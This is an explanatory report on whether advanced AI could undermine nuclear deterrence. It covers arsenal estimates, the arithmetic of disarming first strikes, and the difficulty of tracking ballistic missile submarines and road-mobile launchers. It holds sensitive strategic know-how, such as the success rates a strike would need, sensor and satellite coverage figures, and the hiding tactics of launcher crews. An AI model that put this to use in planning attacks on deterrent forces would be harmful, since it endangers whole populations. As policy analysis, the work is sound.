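# Human-level AI, nuclear deterrence and the economic-disruption argument

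## What mutual assured destruction requires, and how AI might end it

Nuclear deterrence means keeping another state from attacking by threatening nuclear retaliation. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which two states each have second-strike capability, the ability to devastate the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States and the Soviet Union reached that condition during the Cold War.

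Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that AI could take away one side's ability to retaliate. The state with the better AI could then disarm a nuclear rival, or threaten to, at little risk to itself. Their critics expect countermeasures to keep retaliation possible, and they expect AI's largest effects to be economic.

### A condition with several parts

Neither superpower chose MAD as a strategy; both accepted it grudgingly and hoped to escape it, as Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, point out in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a missile defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, and the Soviet Union built an elaborate civil defence programme, but neither effort worked.

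Mutual assured destruction holds only if, after an attack on either side, enough of that side's weapons survive, someone with authority is alive to order retaliation, the order reaches the crews, and enough warheads get past any defences the attacker has. The attacker must also believe all this beforehand, or the threat of retaliation won't deter it. Warhead totals matter less than these conditions. Fifty warheads on a submarine that nobody can find are a stronger deterrent than a thousand in places the enemy can hit.

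Counterforce is the targeting of an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Its most ambitious form is a disarming, or "splendid", first strike, which leaves the opponent with no nuclear weapons to fire back. A lesser aim is damage limitation, which means reducing the number of warheads that hit the attacker's own country. Scholars still disagree about whether any government would start a war if it expected only to limit the damage.

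Strategic stability means that neither side has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more arms. Geist and Lohn divide it by time scale. First-strike stability exists when no state can launch a surprise attack without fearing devastating retaliation. Crisis stability concerns the days when leaders are already under pressure and moving forces to send signals, as in Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s. Arms-race stability holds when neither side can exploit a military inequality. These aims conflict, because massive automatic retaliation is ideal against a surprise attack but disastrous in a crisis, when a mistaken alarm would set it off.

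### What each side has

Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda estimate the size of the world's nuclear arsenals each year for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. *World nuclear forces* (2026) gives the following estimates for the three largest nuclear powers as of January 2026.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 400 | 324 | 775 (475 of them intercontinental) |
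| Warheads for them | 800 | 1,092 | 509 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 280 | 208 | 72 |
| Warheads for them | 1,895 | 928 | 72 |
| Nuclear bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |
| Warheads for them | 805 | 586 | 20 |
| Shorter-range (non-strategic) warheads | 200 | 1,794 | no separate count |
| Total military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Of which deployed | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34, very uncertain |

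China's total includes about 19 warheads that are probably waiting for new missiles. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the rest are in storage. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

The split between land, sea and air is a precaution. As missiles grew more accurate, silos in known locations stopped being safe, so governments moved part of their forces onto submarines and, in Russia and China, onto trucks. Submarines concentrate many warheads in very few targets. The United States has 14 ballistic missile submarines, of which perhaps 10 to 12 carry missiles at any one time. Those submarines carry about 970 warheads in total, or roughly 80 to 100 each. An attack that destroyed everything else but missed one of them would fail, because that submarine could still retaliate.

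China has more intercontinental launchers than either of the others, but it keeps most warheads apart from its missiles, and many of its silos may be empty. Kristensen and Korda count 320 launchers for its silo-based DF-31B missile, while the US Department of Defense assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. An attacker unable to tell full silos from empty ones would have to hit them all. China is also building an early-warning system that could let it fire before incoming warheads arrive. It would then depend less on weapons that can survive an attack, but it would have to decide within minutes whether to fire.

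No treaty now limits any of these forces. New START, the last agreement between the United States and Russia on long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (Outlook India, 2026) explains that it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, and provided for inspections. The treaty counted a bomber as one warhead whatever it carried, which is one reason the estimates above are higher than its cap. Two days after it expired, Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein, in the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that has now passed. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!* (2026), describes the two countries as having no arms control treaty, no tacit understanding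 and no talks on a new treaty, for the first time since the 1970s. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a while. The United States wants any new deal to include China.

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), in *From declaration to feasibility* (2026), calls the language modest and non-committal. It suggests that China might accept the old ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers as a voluntary limit, since it would still be below that number if it filled every launcher it has. The estimates in the table support this, with 475 intercontinental missiles, 72 missiles on submarines and 20 bombers adding up to 567.

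The expiry of New START affects first strikes because an attacker who wants to destroy every launcher has to know how many there are. The treaty's data exchanges gave each side that number. Without declarations or inspections, each side has to estimate it, and the uncertainty also makes each more suspicious of what the other is building.

The three leaders in Shenzhen also repeated Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The boldest claims about AI imply that such a war could be won.

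### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. The most confident predictions about the end of mutual assured destruction concern superintelligence. They apply to human-level AI only on the further assumption that superintelligence would follow it within months or a few years.

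In late 2026 the best AI systems can do long stretches of expert work but still need people for much of the rest. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on tasks it has timed with skilled humans, estimated that the length of task Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time is at least 16 hours, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tests are unreliable beyond that point. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a researcher a few days, with people setting the priorities. Forecasts of what comes next differ by decades. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told The Decoder in May 2026 that there was a roughly 60% chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. The median expert surveyed by the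 Forecasting Research Institute for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, since the institute required AGI to beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

### Three ways to defeat retaliation

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI and other global risks, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways a state could end mutual assured destruction. It could destroy a rival's whole arsenal in a "splendid first strike", which would require locating every submarine, mobile launcher and silo. It could disable the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack,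 support decisions and carry orders to the forces. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fires.

Each of these breaks the chain at a different place. A strike on the weapons has to reach all of them at nearly the same moment, because any crew that survives the first minutes may fire. An attack on the command system leaves the weapons intact, so the disruption has to last until someone destroys them or the rival gives in. It also fails if commanders have the authority to launch on their own. Missile defence leaves the rival free to choose when, where and how many missiles to launch.

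An attacker can also combine these methods, so the fact that no single one is likely to be perfect is not enough reason to reject the whole idea.

### Why 99% is too low

Simple arithmetic shows how demanding a disarming strike is. Suppose a state has *n* launchers and an attacker destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average, *n*(1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*ⁿ.

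If an attacker strikes 100 launchers and destroys each with probability *p* = 0.99, one launcher survives on average. The chance that none survive is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance that three or more survive is about 8%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs *p* of about 0.999, which means cutting the failure rate per launcher from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. Having more launchers also helps the defender. Against 400 launchers, the size of the American land-based missile force, *p* = 0.99 gives less than a 2% chance of destroying them all.

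The 0.999 figure also has to cover every step in the attack. The attacker must find the launcher, track it until the weapon arrives, and hit it, and the weapon must work. If those four steps are equally reliable, each must succeed about 99.975% of the time.

Combining methods makes the attacker's task easier. Suppose the strike still destroys each launcher with probability 0.99, and missile defence then stops 90% of the surviving missiles (assuming one warhead each). The chance that a given launcher delivers its warhead falls to 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. This meets the 0.999 standard, so the attacker again has a 90% chance of escaping retaliation. MAD could therefore fail even if no tracking system ever reaches 99.9%.

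These figures all assume that failures are independent, but real failures often have a common cause. A storm can blind the same type of sensor across a whole region. A decoy that fools an image-recognition program in one forest will probably fool the same program in the next. A second shot at each launcher would raise *p* from 0.99 to 0.9999 if the two shots failed for unrelated reasons, but a launcher that the attacker never found will survive both.

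For a given average chance of destroying each launcher, shared failures can make the attacker more likely to destroy them all, but they also leave more survivors when the attack fails. Suppose the attacker's system destroys each launcher with probability 0.9995 on 95 days out of 100, and a shared flaw cuts this to 0.8 on the other five. The average per launcher is still about 0.99, but the chance of destroying all 100 is about 90%, compared with 37% if failures were independent. On the bad days, about 20 launchers survive. In the extreme case, where the system destroys either everything or nothing, an average of 0.99 means a 99% chance of total success and a 1% chance of facing the entire force.

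An attacker therefore needs to know how likely a shared flaw is, as well as the average success rate against a single launcher, which it might measure in exercises. If there is a 5% chance of one serious shared flaw, the chance of a clean strike cannot exceed 95%, whatever else improves. Peacetime tests can uncover some flaws, but they cannot rehearse the whole attack against an enemy who is trying to prevent it and may be saving its best countermeasure. Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, a claim the president might not simply accept.

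### The claim that AI would be enough

The earlier, more cautious form of the claim came from RAND, Geist and Lohn's institute, which held three workshops for nuclear specialists and AI researchers in May and June 2017, looking ahead to 2040. Participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could badly damage strategic stability, but disagreed about how. At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could let a state track and target an opponent's retaliatory forces. A group that included a prominent AI researcher disagreed. Its members thought that most machine-learning methods are inherently vulnerable to false inputs, which states would be able to use to hide their launchers. The nuclear specialists had more faith in AI here than the people who worked on it, which is some reason for caution about expert opinion in either field, though the groups were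 small and the technology has changed enormously since.

Geist and Lohn accept that, in an extreme case, AI could undermine MAD and make nuclear war winnable. Their main concern is that a tracking system can push rivals into dangerous choices even if they only believe it works. They suggest that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than an effective one. By the time they wrote, Russia had revealed Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with an enormous warhead. Geist and Lohn interpret it as a last-ditch means of retaliation, designed to get around American defences with the help of AI, whereas Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon.

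They set superintelligence aside because it would either save or destroy humanity, making nuclear strategy largely irrelevant. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, does consider it in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would probably be decisive enough "even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". The political scientist James Fearon is among those who reject this.

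Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers, each better than the best humans, could compress a century of military development into less than a decade, and that robot factories could turn the designs into weapons at enormous scale. The results would help with all three routes. Better sensors and analysis would find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip into enemy territory to sabotage nuclear forces and kill their commanders. Factories would produce thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He also cites superhuman hacking and the possibility of inventions that nobody can yet describe. If progress from human-level AI to superintelligence is very fast, he thinks a lead of months might be enough.

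His main historical comparison, the Gulf War of 1991, is weaker than it looks. A coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Losing one tank for every hundred destroyed is an overwhelming victory in a conventional war, but a nuclear attacker that stopped 99% of Russia's deployed warheads would still be hit by 18. The same problem applies to his example of Iran's attack on Israel, in which defenders intercepted 99% of 300 missiles and three got through.

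The argument is strongest on speed and quantity. If interceptors are cheap enough to fire thousands at each missile, and they fail independently of one another, they may stop almost all of the last one per cent of missiles. The missiles they would face also change slowly. Kristensen and Korda report that America's new Sentinel missile is at least four years late, so the Minuteman III will stay in service until at least 2050, and that Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule. A country that needs two decades to replace a missile could not keep up with a rival that makes a decade of progress in a year. The result would be a window of vulnerability, a period in which one side has a new capability that the other cannot yet counter.

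But the attacker would also have to build sensors across oceans, millions of drones and hundreds of thousands of interceptors, and a rival could see much of that coming. Without waiting for a new generation of weapons, the rival could send more submarines to sea, delegate launch authority or put its missiles on hair-trigger alert. Aschenbrenner himself concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical frictions would slow things down. On the other side, Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff "could really change the calculus" on deterrence. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the country leading in AI could build working hardware faster than a threatened nuclear power could adapt.

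Proponents of the economic-disruption argument respond that countermeasures will preserve enough retaliatory force to deter an attack, even by a rival with much better AI. They expect AI mainly to disrupt work, output and public finance, not to end nuclear deterrence.

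## Tracking ballistic missile submarines

Submarines at sea are the hardest nuclear weapons to find, so anyone who claims that AI could end mutual assured destruction has to explain how it would track them.

### Why submarines are hard to find

Seawater is almost opaque to radar and other electromagnetic waves. Sound travels farther, but only low frequencies cover long distances, and the ocean distorts them. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that missile submarines are also hard to track because engineers design them for silence and commercial shipping keeps making the oceans louder.

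Navies search for submarines with sonar. Passive sonar listens for a boat's machinery and propeller, and gives the direction of a sound but only a rough distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find a boat that makes almost no noise. But the boat can hear the pulse from much farther away than the sender can hear the echo, which gives its captain time to move away.

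At any distance, a quiet submarine sounds fainter than the sea around it. Tom Stefanick notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) that nuclear submarines have such trouble detecting each other that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009. He also cites a Chinese naval study that estimated how far away American equipment could hear Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa. For a slow submarine, the estimates were 1 to 6 km for a line of microphones towed behind a ship and 5 to 63 km for a large array on the seabed. At higher speeds, which a missile submarine on patrol has little reason to use, they rose to 3 to 49 km for the towed line and 50 to 90 km for the seabed array.

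The ranges vary so much because they depend on the water as well as the submarine. In the deep South China Sea, background noise changes by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, where Russia keeps missile submarines, background noise has been rising by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in sound power. EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection* summarises modelling by NATO scientists in which warming shortens sonar range in the North Atlantic and the western Pacific.

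Submarines can be detected in other ways too, but mostly at short range. A steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field enough to detect at about 1 km. That distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector needs a thousand times the sensitivity to work ten times as far away. Some people claim a range of 6 km for new quantum sensors, but Stefanick thinks decoys would easily fool anything so sensitive. Satellite radar can sometimes detect the surface traces of a submarine's wake, but the chances fall sharply if the submarine is slow or deep, or the wind is strong. Satellite lasers can't penetrate cloud, which covers between 50% and nearly 80% of the Taiwan Strait.

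### What AI could add

AI is most likely to help with passive sonar, where the task is to recognise a faint pattern in a noisy recording. According to Stefanick, neural networks do best when engineers combine them with models of ocean physics, but they still perform worse as the signal gets fainter relative to the noise. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), Eli Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection. He expects the improvement to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

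A more ambitious proposal is to combine sonar with magnetic readings, satellite images of wakes and intercepted messages. Two weak clues can be convincing together if they are independent, but it is hard to get both about the same submarine. A sonar with a range of 10 km covers 100 times the area of a magnetic detector with a range of 1 km, so 99% of the sonar's contacts would be out of the detector's range unless someone moved it closer.

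A sensor with detection radius *r* covers an area of π*r*², so watching 30 million square kilometres of ocean takes about 3,800 sensors if *r* is 50 km, 95,000 if it is 10 km and 9.5 million if it is 1 km. The true numbers are about 20% higher, because circles can't cover a surface without overlapping. If engineers make submarines quiet enough to halve the distance at which they can be heard, the hunter needs four times as many sensors.

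If each sensor costs $100,000 to build, lay and maintain, the 10 km network would cost about $9.5 billion, which a great power could afford, and the 1 km network would cost about $950 billion. AI could help a country hunting submarines either by extending the detection radius or by making sensors very cheap to manufacture, and the second possibility gets less attention than it deserves.

More sensors also raise more false alarms. If each sensor made one decision an hour and wrongly reported a submarine once in 10,000 decisions, the 95,000 sensors would produce nine or ten false contacts an hour, about as many as the real ones if ten submarines were at sea. The 9.5 million sensors would produce 950 false contacts an hour for the same ten submarines. Less sensitive software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more submarines.

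Tracking software joins successive contacts into paths, and false contacts can form paths that look like real ones. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. This is a serious objection to the idea that greater intelligence alone would solve the problem. But the threshold depends on the sensors, and an advanced AI might design better ones.

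### Holding every boat at once

Tracking submarines follows the same arithmetic as destroying launchers. If an attacker tracks each of five boats 90% of the time, and the gaps in tracking are independent, it tracks all five at once only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). That percentage depends heavily on how many boats are at sea.

| Boats at sea | All tracked at once, if each is tracked 90% of the time | All tracked at once, if each is tracked 99% of the time |
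|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |

These percentages are less reassuring for the defender than they look, because the attacker can choose when to strike. If it is tracking all five boats 59% of the time, it may only have to wait a few days. The main reason for it to hold back is doubt about whether its fifth track is a submarine, a decoy or a string of false alarms.

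Underwater drones could follow submarines instead of waiting for them to pass. CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection* describes SHARK, a drone sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, as an active-sonar vehicle for detecting and tracking stealthy submarines. But endurance is a problem, because a missile submarine can stay submerged for months. Stefanick cites a Chinese calculation that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km an hour, which would take about 12 days. At twice that speed, it would last little more than a day.

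The drones would therefore have to work in relays, and since nobody knows where the submarine will go, replacements would have to be waiting everywhere. Stefanick assumes that a drone can call for a replacement from up to 10 km away. Covering 10 million square kilometres then takes about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. The number on station depends on how far a drone can signal without giving itself away, so better batteries would not reduce it. A drone that did not try to hide could signal farther, but the submarine's crew would know it was there and could try to evade it.

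### The Cold War precedent

At times from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines. Winter-Levy says this was because Soviet boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, most famously the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to reach the open ocean. American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, could wait outside a port and follow a missile submarine as it left instead of searching for it. They were quiet enough to manoeuvre at speed without being heard, so they could work out a target's position from the direction of its sound alone.

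David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that with Soviet missile submarines "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". He said that American submarines trailed the boats at sea, and he was confident that the navy could do serious damage to the Soviet force at very short notice. This is one admiral's recollection, and the claim was never tested in war. But the navy had the submarines for such a campaign, with 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, compared with 50 in the whole fleet in 2022. Its Maritime Strategy, published in 1986, said that they would attack Soviet missile submarines in a war.

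The Soviet Union adapted by keeping its missile submarines in "bastions", defended waters close to home, and by building quieter boats. The Akula, a late Soviet attack submarine, was about as hard to detect as the American Los Angeles class. The CIA reported in 1972 that the Soviet Navy knew of American proposals to trail its missile submarines and expected to meet Western boats on the routes to the open sea. Navies can search behind their own submarines for anyone following them, which CIA analysts called "delousing".

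The American advantage lasted for years, and the Soviet Union needed new boats and new ways of operating to reduce it, which suggests that countermeasures can take a long time to work. The public could not have known how exposed the Soviet submarines were, which is a reason for some caution about Stefanick's paper, which relies on open sources. Still, tracking the submarines would not by itself have disarmed the Soviet Union, which also had land-based missiles. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an acoustic lead over Russia or China.

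### Measures and countermeasures

Stefanick mainly argues that new undersea technology protects missile submarines more easily than it threatens them. A navy defending a bastion can use active sonar freely because it has no need to hide. It can recharge drones nearby, connect seabed sensors to the shore by cable, and lay mines that it controls remotely. Its aircraft can patrol overhead, protected by land-based air defences. It can also record the local waters for years and train its AI on the recordings, while an intruder has only the data it can collect in secret.

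He describes the contest as a race between two random searches. If the defender's sensors find the intruder at an average rate *a*, and the intruder finds the missile submarine at an average rate *b*, the defender succeeds first with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). With enough sensors to make *a* three times *b*, the defender wins 75% of the time. An intruder that finds its target has to keep following it, and the missile submarine can lead it through a field of sensors.

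Decoys make the search longer. The simplest is a recording of a submarine played through an underwater loudspeaker. Shallow water makes the recording more convincing at long range by filtering out the high frequencies that would distinguish it from a real submarine. Russia advertises a drone called Surrogat, with a range of about 1,400 km, that can imitate a submarine and draw hunters away, though Stefanick could not confirm how well it works. Defenders can also jam sonar, or feed false targets to radar satellites if they know exactly where the satellites are. Geist and a RAND colleague, Marjory Blumenthal, have suggested that deception will be AI's "killer app" in military affairs. Stefanick is more cautious about AI's role because ordinary recordings already work well.

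On this evidence, Stefanick judges that missile submarines will probably remain a reliable means of retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond. He calls American boats at sea "essentially invulnerable". But he assumes that the United States and its allies on one side, and China and Russia on the other, will improve their sensors at roughly the same pace. The AI in his paper is signal-processing software, and he does not consider a country whose automated engineers put it many years ahead of its rivals. Such a country might make sensors by the million, though it could not change how fast a magnetic field weakens with distance. Stefanick argues that a rival would see any ocean-wide network being built and could start jamming and deceiving it well in advance. This argument is less persuasive if construction takes only months.

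### The case for transparent oceans

Others expect submarines to become easy to find much sooner. Asia Times reports that David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, thinks AI could make the oceans transparent in the mid-2030s, much as radar did for the skies. A system that kept learning from past movements would predict where submarines were going, so hunters could get there first. Shamim Quadir, writing for the same university, argues that AI, sensor networks and autonomous vehicles are together making submarines less safe than they were when hunters relied almost entirely on listening.

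Software that predicts a submarine's movements could reduce the area a hunter has to search. If it could narrow a boat's position to a tenth of its patrol area, the hunter would need a tenth of the sensors. But a captain can choose a route at random, which past data can't predict. Fearon mentions randomisation and decoys among a defender's options in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A submarine's duties and the shape of the seabed still limit where it can go, so some patterns would remain.

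Some Chinese articles, possibly published with state approval, go further and claim that such a system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, reply that this would take many layers of connected active and passive sensors, and presumably a lot of data on how the target submarines sound. Even if the 5% figure were right, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten submarines survived, assuming each one's survival was independent of the others'.

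China is building part of such a network. Small Wars Journal describes China's Transparent Ocean Initiative as a monitoring system stretching from the seabed to space, intended partly to track submarines in the South China Sea. The system could make the area much more dangerous for American attack submarines. American missile submarines don't need to go there, so the network does more to protect China's deterrent than to threaten America's.

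### American, Russian and Chinese boats

A missile submarine's exposure depends heavily on which country operates it. American boats sail directly into tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese boats mostly stay in bastions, which Stefanick roughly estimates at 3 million square kilometres for each country, and their ports are close to American allies. Russia's northern submarine bases are now within 200 km of NATO territory because Finland has joined the alliance.

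Even so, searching a bastion would be slow, as Stefanick's arithmetic shows. He imagines ten American attack submarines hunting five missile submarines, each of which patrols a separate area of 600,000 square kilometres whose boundaries the Americans know. Two hunters search each area at 10 km an hour and detect everything within 10 km. Each hunter sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour, so a pair needs 1,500 hours, or about 63 days, to cover its area.

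That would be enough to find a stationary boat, but a moving one can slip into water the hunters have already searched. The chance of finding a moving boat by time *t* is roughly 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the 63 days. It reaches 95% after about 180 days. The chance of having found all five boats is about 10% after 60 days and 77% after 180. The model leaves out decoys, false alarms and attacks on the hunters. If the same ten submarines searched 30 million square kilometres of open ocean on the same assumptions, reaching 95% for each boat would take about five years.

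The United States could avoid most of this by following every boat from port in peacetime. James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, recommended this for Chinese submarines in testimony to Congress in 2018, because he did not think the navy could be sure of finding them once a crisis began. Following them all would tie up a large share of the navy's attack submarines, which it would also need to defend Taiwan and protect its aircraft carriers.

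The main weakness of the Russian and Chinese forces is that they keep few submarines at sea. Satellites can see submarines in port, so a surprise attack would catch them there. An attacker that tracked each submarine at sea 90% of the time would be tracking all of them 90% of the time if one were out, and 81% of the time if two were. Russia came closer to having so few at sea in the 1990s, when its patrols became much rarer. Sending more submarines out in a crisis would help if there were enough warning.

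China is working to reduce this weakness. Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, calls its naval programme arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War. In 2009, American naval intelligence rated China's Jin-class missile submarines noisier than the Akula, but by 2023 American specialists thought China was close to building world-class nuclear submarines.

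Russia and China, whose submarines are more exposed, currently depend on them less than the United States does. The United States assigns about half of its stockpile to submarines, compared with about a fifth for Russia and an eighth for China. An attacker that found every Chinese missile submarine would still have to find the missiles that China moves around by road.

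## Finding road-mobile missiles

Russia and China keep some of their land-based nuclear missiles on large trucks, called transporter erector launchers, which carry a missile, raise it upright and fire it. The United States has none, because putting nuclear missiles on public roads looked politically impossible. A truck is much easier to see than a submarine, since light and radar travel freely through air. Its crew can protect it by driving away from any location the enemy has mapped and then getting under cover.

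### How launchers hide, and why software might find them

Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that crews drive their launchers in short bursts from one hiding place to the next, often at night or under heavy cloud, and park under netting or bridges or in tunnels. A launcher is therefore in view only a small part of the time.

Winter-Levy calls this kind of search a proven use of AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images, aircraft data and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. China parades its launchers through Beijing, and their photographs, weights and speeds are easy to find, so engineers have plenty of examples to train an image-recognition program on.

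The supply of images keeps growing. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, report that the company Planet photographs the whole earth every day at a resolution of 4 metres. Its 21 sharper satellites can photograph a given place about six times a day at a resolution of half a metre. A launcher about 20 metres long is five pixels long in the daily images and forty pixels long in the sharper ones. Software could search a whole country for forty-pixel objects several times a day, which no team of analysts could do.

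### From Iraq to Iran

The best-known attempt to hunt mobile missiles failed. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers, and coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers. The US Air Force's Gulf War Air Power Survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. It judged that most of what the crews hit were decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles. The coalition controlled the air over mostly open desert, so lack of access does not explain the failure.

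The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think the example is out of date. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, they write that the United States has since gained better radar satellites, drones, unattended ground sensors, and much faster ways to process data and send it to commanders. They still call finding mobile forces a major challenge.

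Israel had more success against Iran in 2025. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Israel had prepared for years and had smuggled attack drones into Iran. Israel claims it destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran's first two waves contained 150 missiles, and the later ones only tens.

If the Israeli figure is right, about 240 launchers survived. The campaign was still a great success against conventional missiles, but it would have been a catastrophe if the surviving launchers had carried nuclear ones. Israel could also keep hunting for days, using what it learned from each launch, while an attacker facing nuclear missiles has to finish before the surviving crews fire. Israel also had aircraft over Iran, which the United States could not count on having over China.

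### Watching the roads from orbit

Lieber and Press's brief summarises their longer article, *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), which modelled how well satellites and aircraft could watch North Korea's roads. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), they assumed that satellites would pass over every 24 minutes, with drones and other aircraft watching from farther away. They thought this could be enough to track launchers in real time, even if the crews used concealment and deception.

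North Korea is a favourable case for the attacker because it is small and has sea on two sides, so aircraft can observe much of it without crossing the border. China is about 80 times as large, and aircraft outside its borders can't observe most of the interior. An attacker would have to rely almost entirely on satellites to search China or Russia.

Cameras on satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, and Fetter and Sankaran estimate that land has both about 30% of the time. They checked a year of weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that satellites could have seen all four at once in only 64 of 8,760 hours, or 0.7%. That is close to the 0.8% (0.3⁴) expected if each base were visible 30% of the time, independently of the others.

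Radar works at night and through cloud, but each mode has its own limits. Synthetic aperture radar uses the satellite's motion to build a sharp picture, but the sharper the picture, the smaller the area it covers. Moving-target radar detects vehicles by the slight change in frequency that their motion gives to the echo, so it loses a launcher that stops.

In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites for finding mobile missiles. Fetter and Sankaran give its cost as $66 billion to $95 billion, including 20 years of operation. The satellites could have imaged a given area at a resolution of 1 metre 20% to 40% of the time. On the most optimistic assumptions, they could have watched for fairly fast vehicles 40% to 67% of the time. Raising the imaging coverage to 75% would have taken 88 satellites, at roughly $1 billion for each extra one.

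The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, much less than those in the 2007 study, but each surveys the ground at about a hundredth of the rate. Matching the capacity of one large satellite would therefore take about a hundred of them and cost $500 million to $1 billion, a modest saving. The bigger advantage of small satellites is that one passes overhead more often. Mass production could also lower the price. SpaceX makes its Starlink communication satellites for about $250,000 each, and if an AI-run factory brought radar satellites anywhere near that price, constant coverage would become affordable.

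Coverage might still not be enough. Thomas MacDonald, in *Hide and Seek* (2021), his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated constellations of radar satellites, their chances of detecting launchers, and the attacker's growing uncertainty about where each launcher had gone. He then planned attacks on the model forces of a peer of the attacker and of a weaker state. Tracking required 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and the whole system would cost a few hundred billion dollars. He concluded that cheap countermeasures, some already available, would probably defeat it.

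A research proposal along the same lines, published in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021), explains why short gaps in satellite coverage matter so much. Satellite passes are predictable, so a crew can hide while a satellite is overhead and drive when none is. The attacker won't see the launcher again until the crew makes a mistake or runs out of hiding places. At 40 km an hour, the launcher can travel up to 16 km in a 24-minute gap. After ten such gaps it could be 160 km away, and the area in which it might be hiding would be 100 times as large as after one.

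In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald argued that earlier scholars had tacitly assumed crews would operate their launchers badly. He thinks simple changes in how crews operate are enough to make mobile missiles survivable today.

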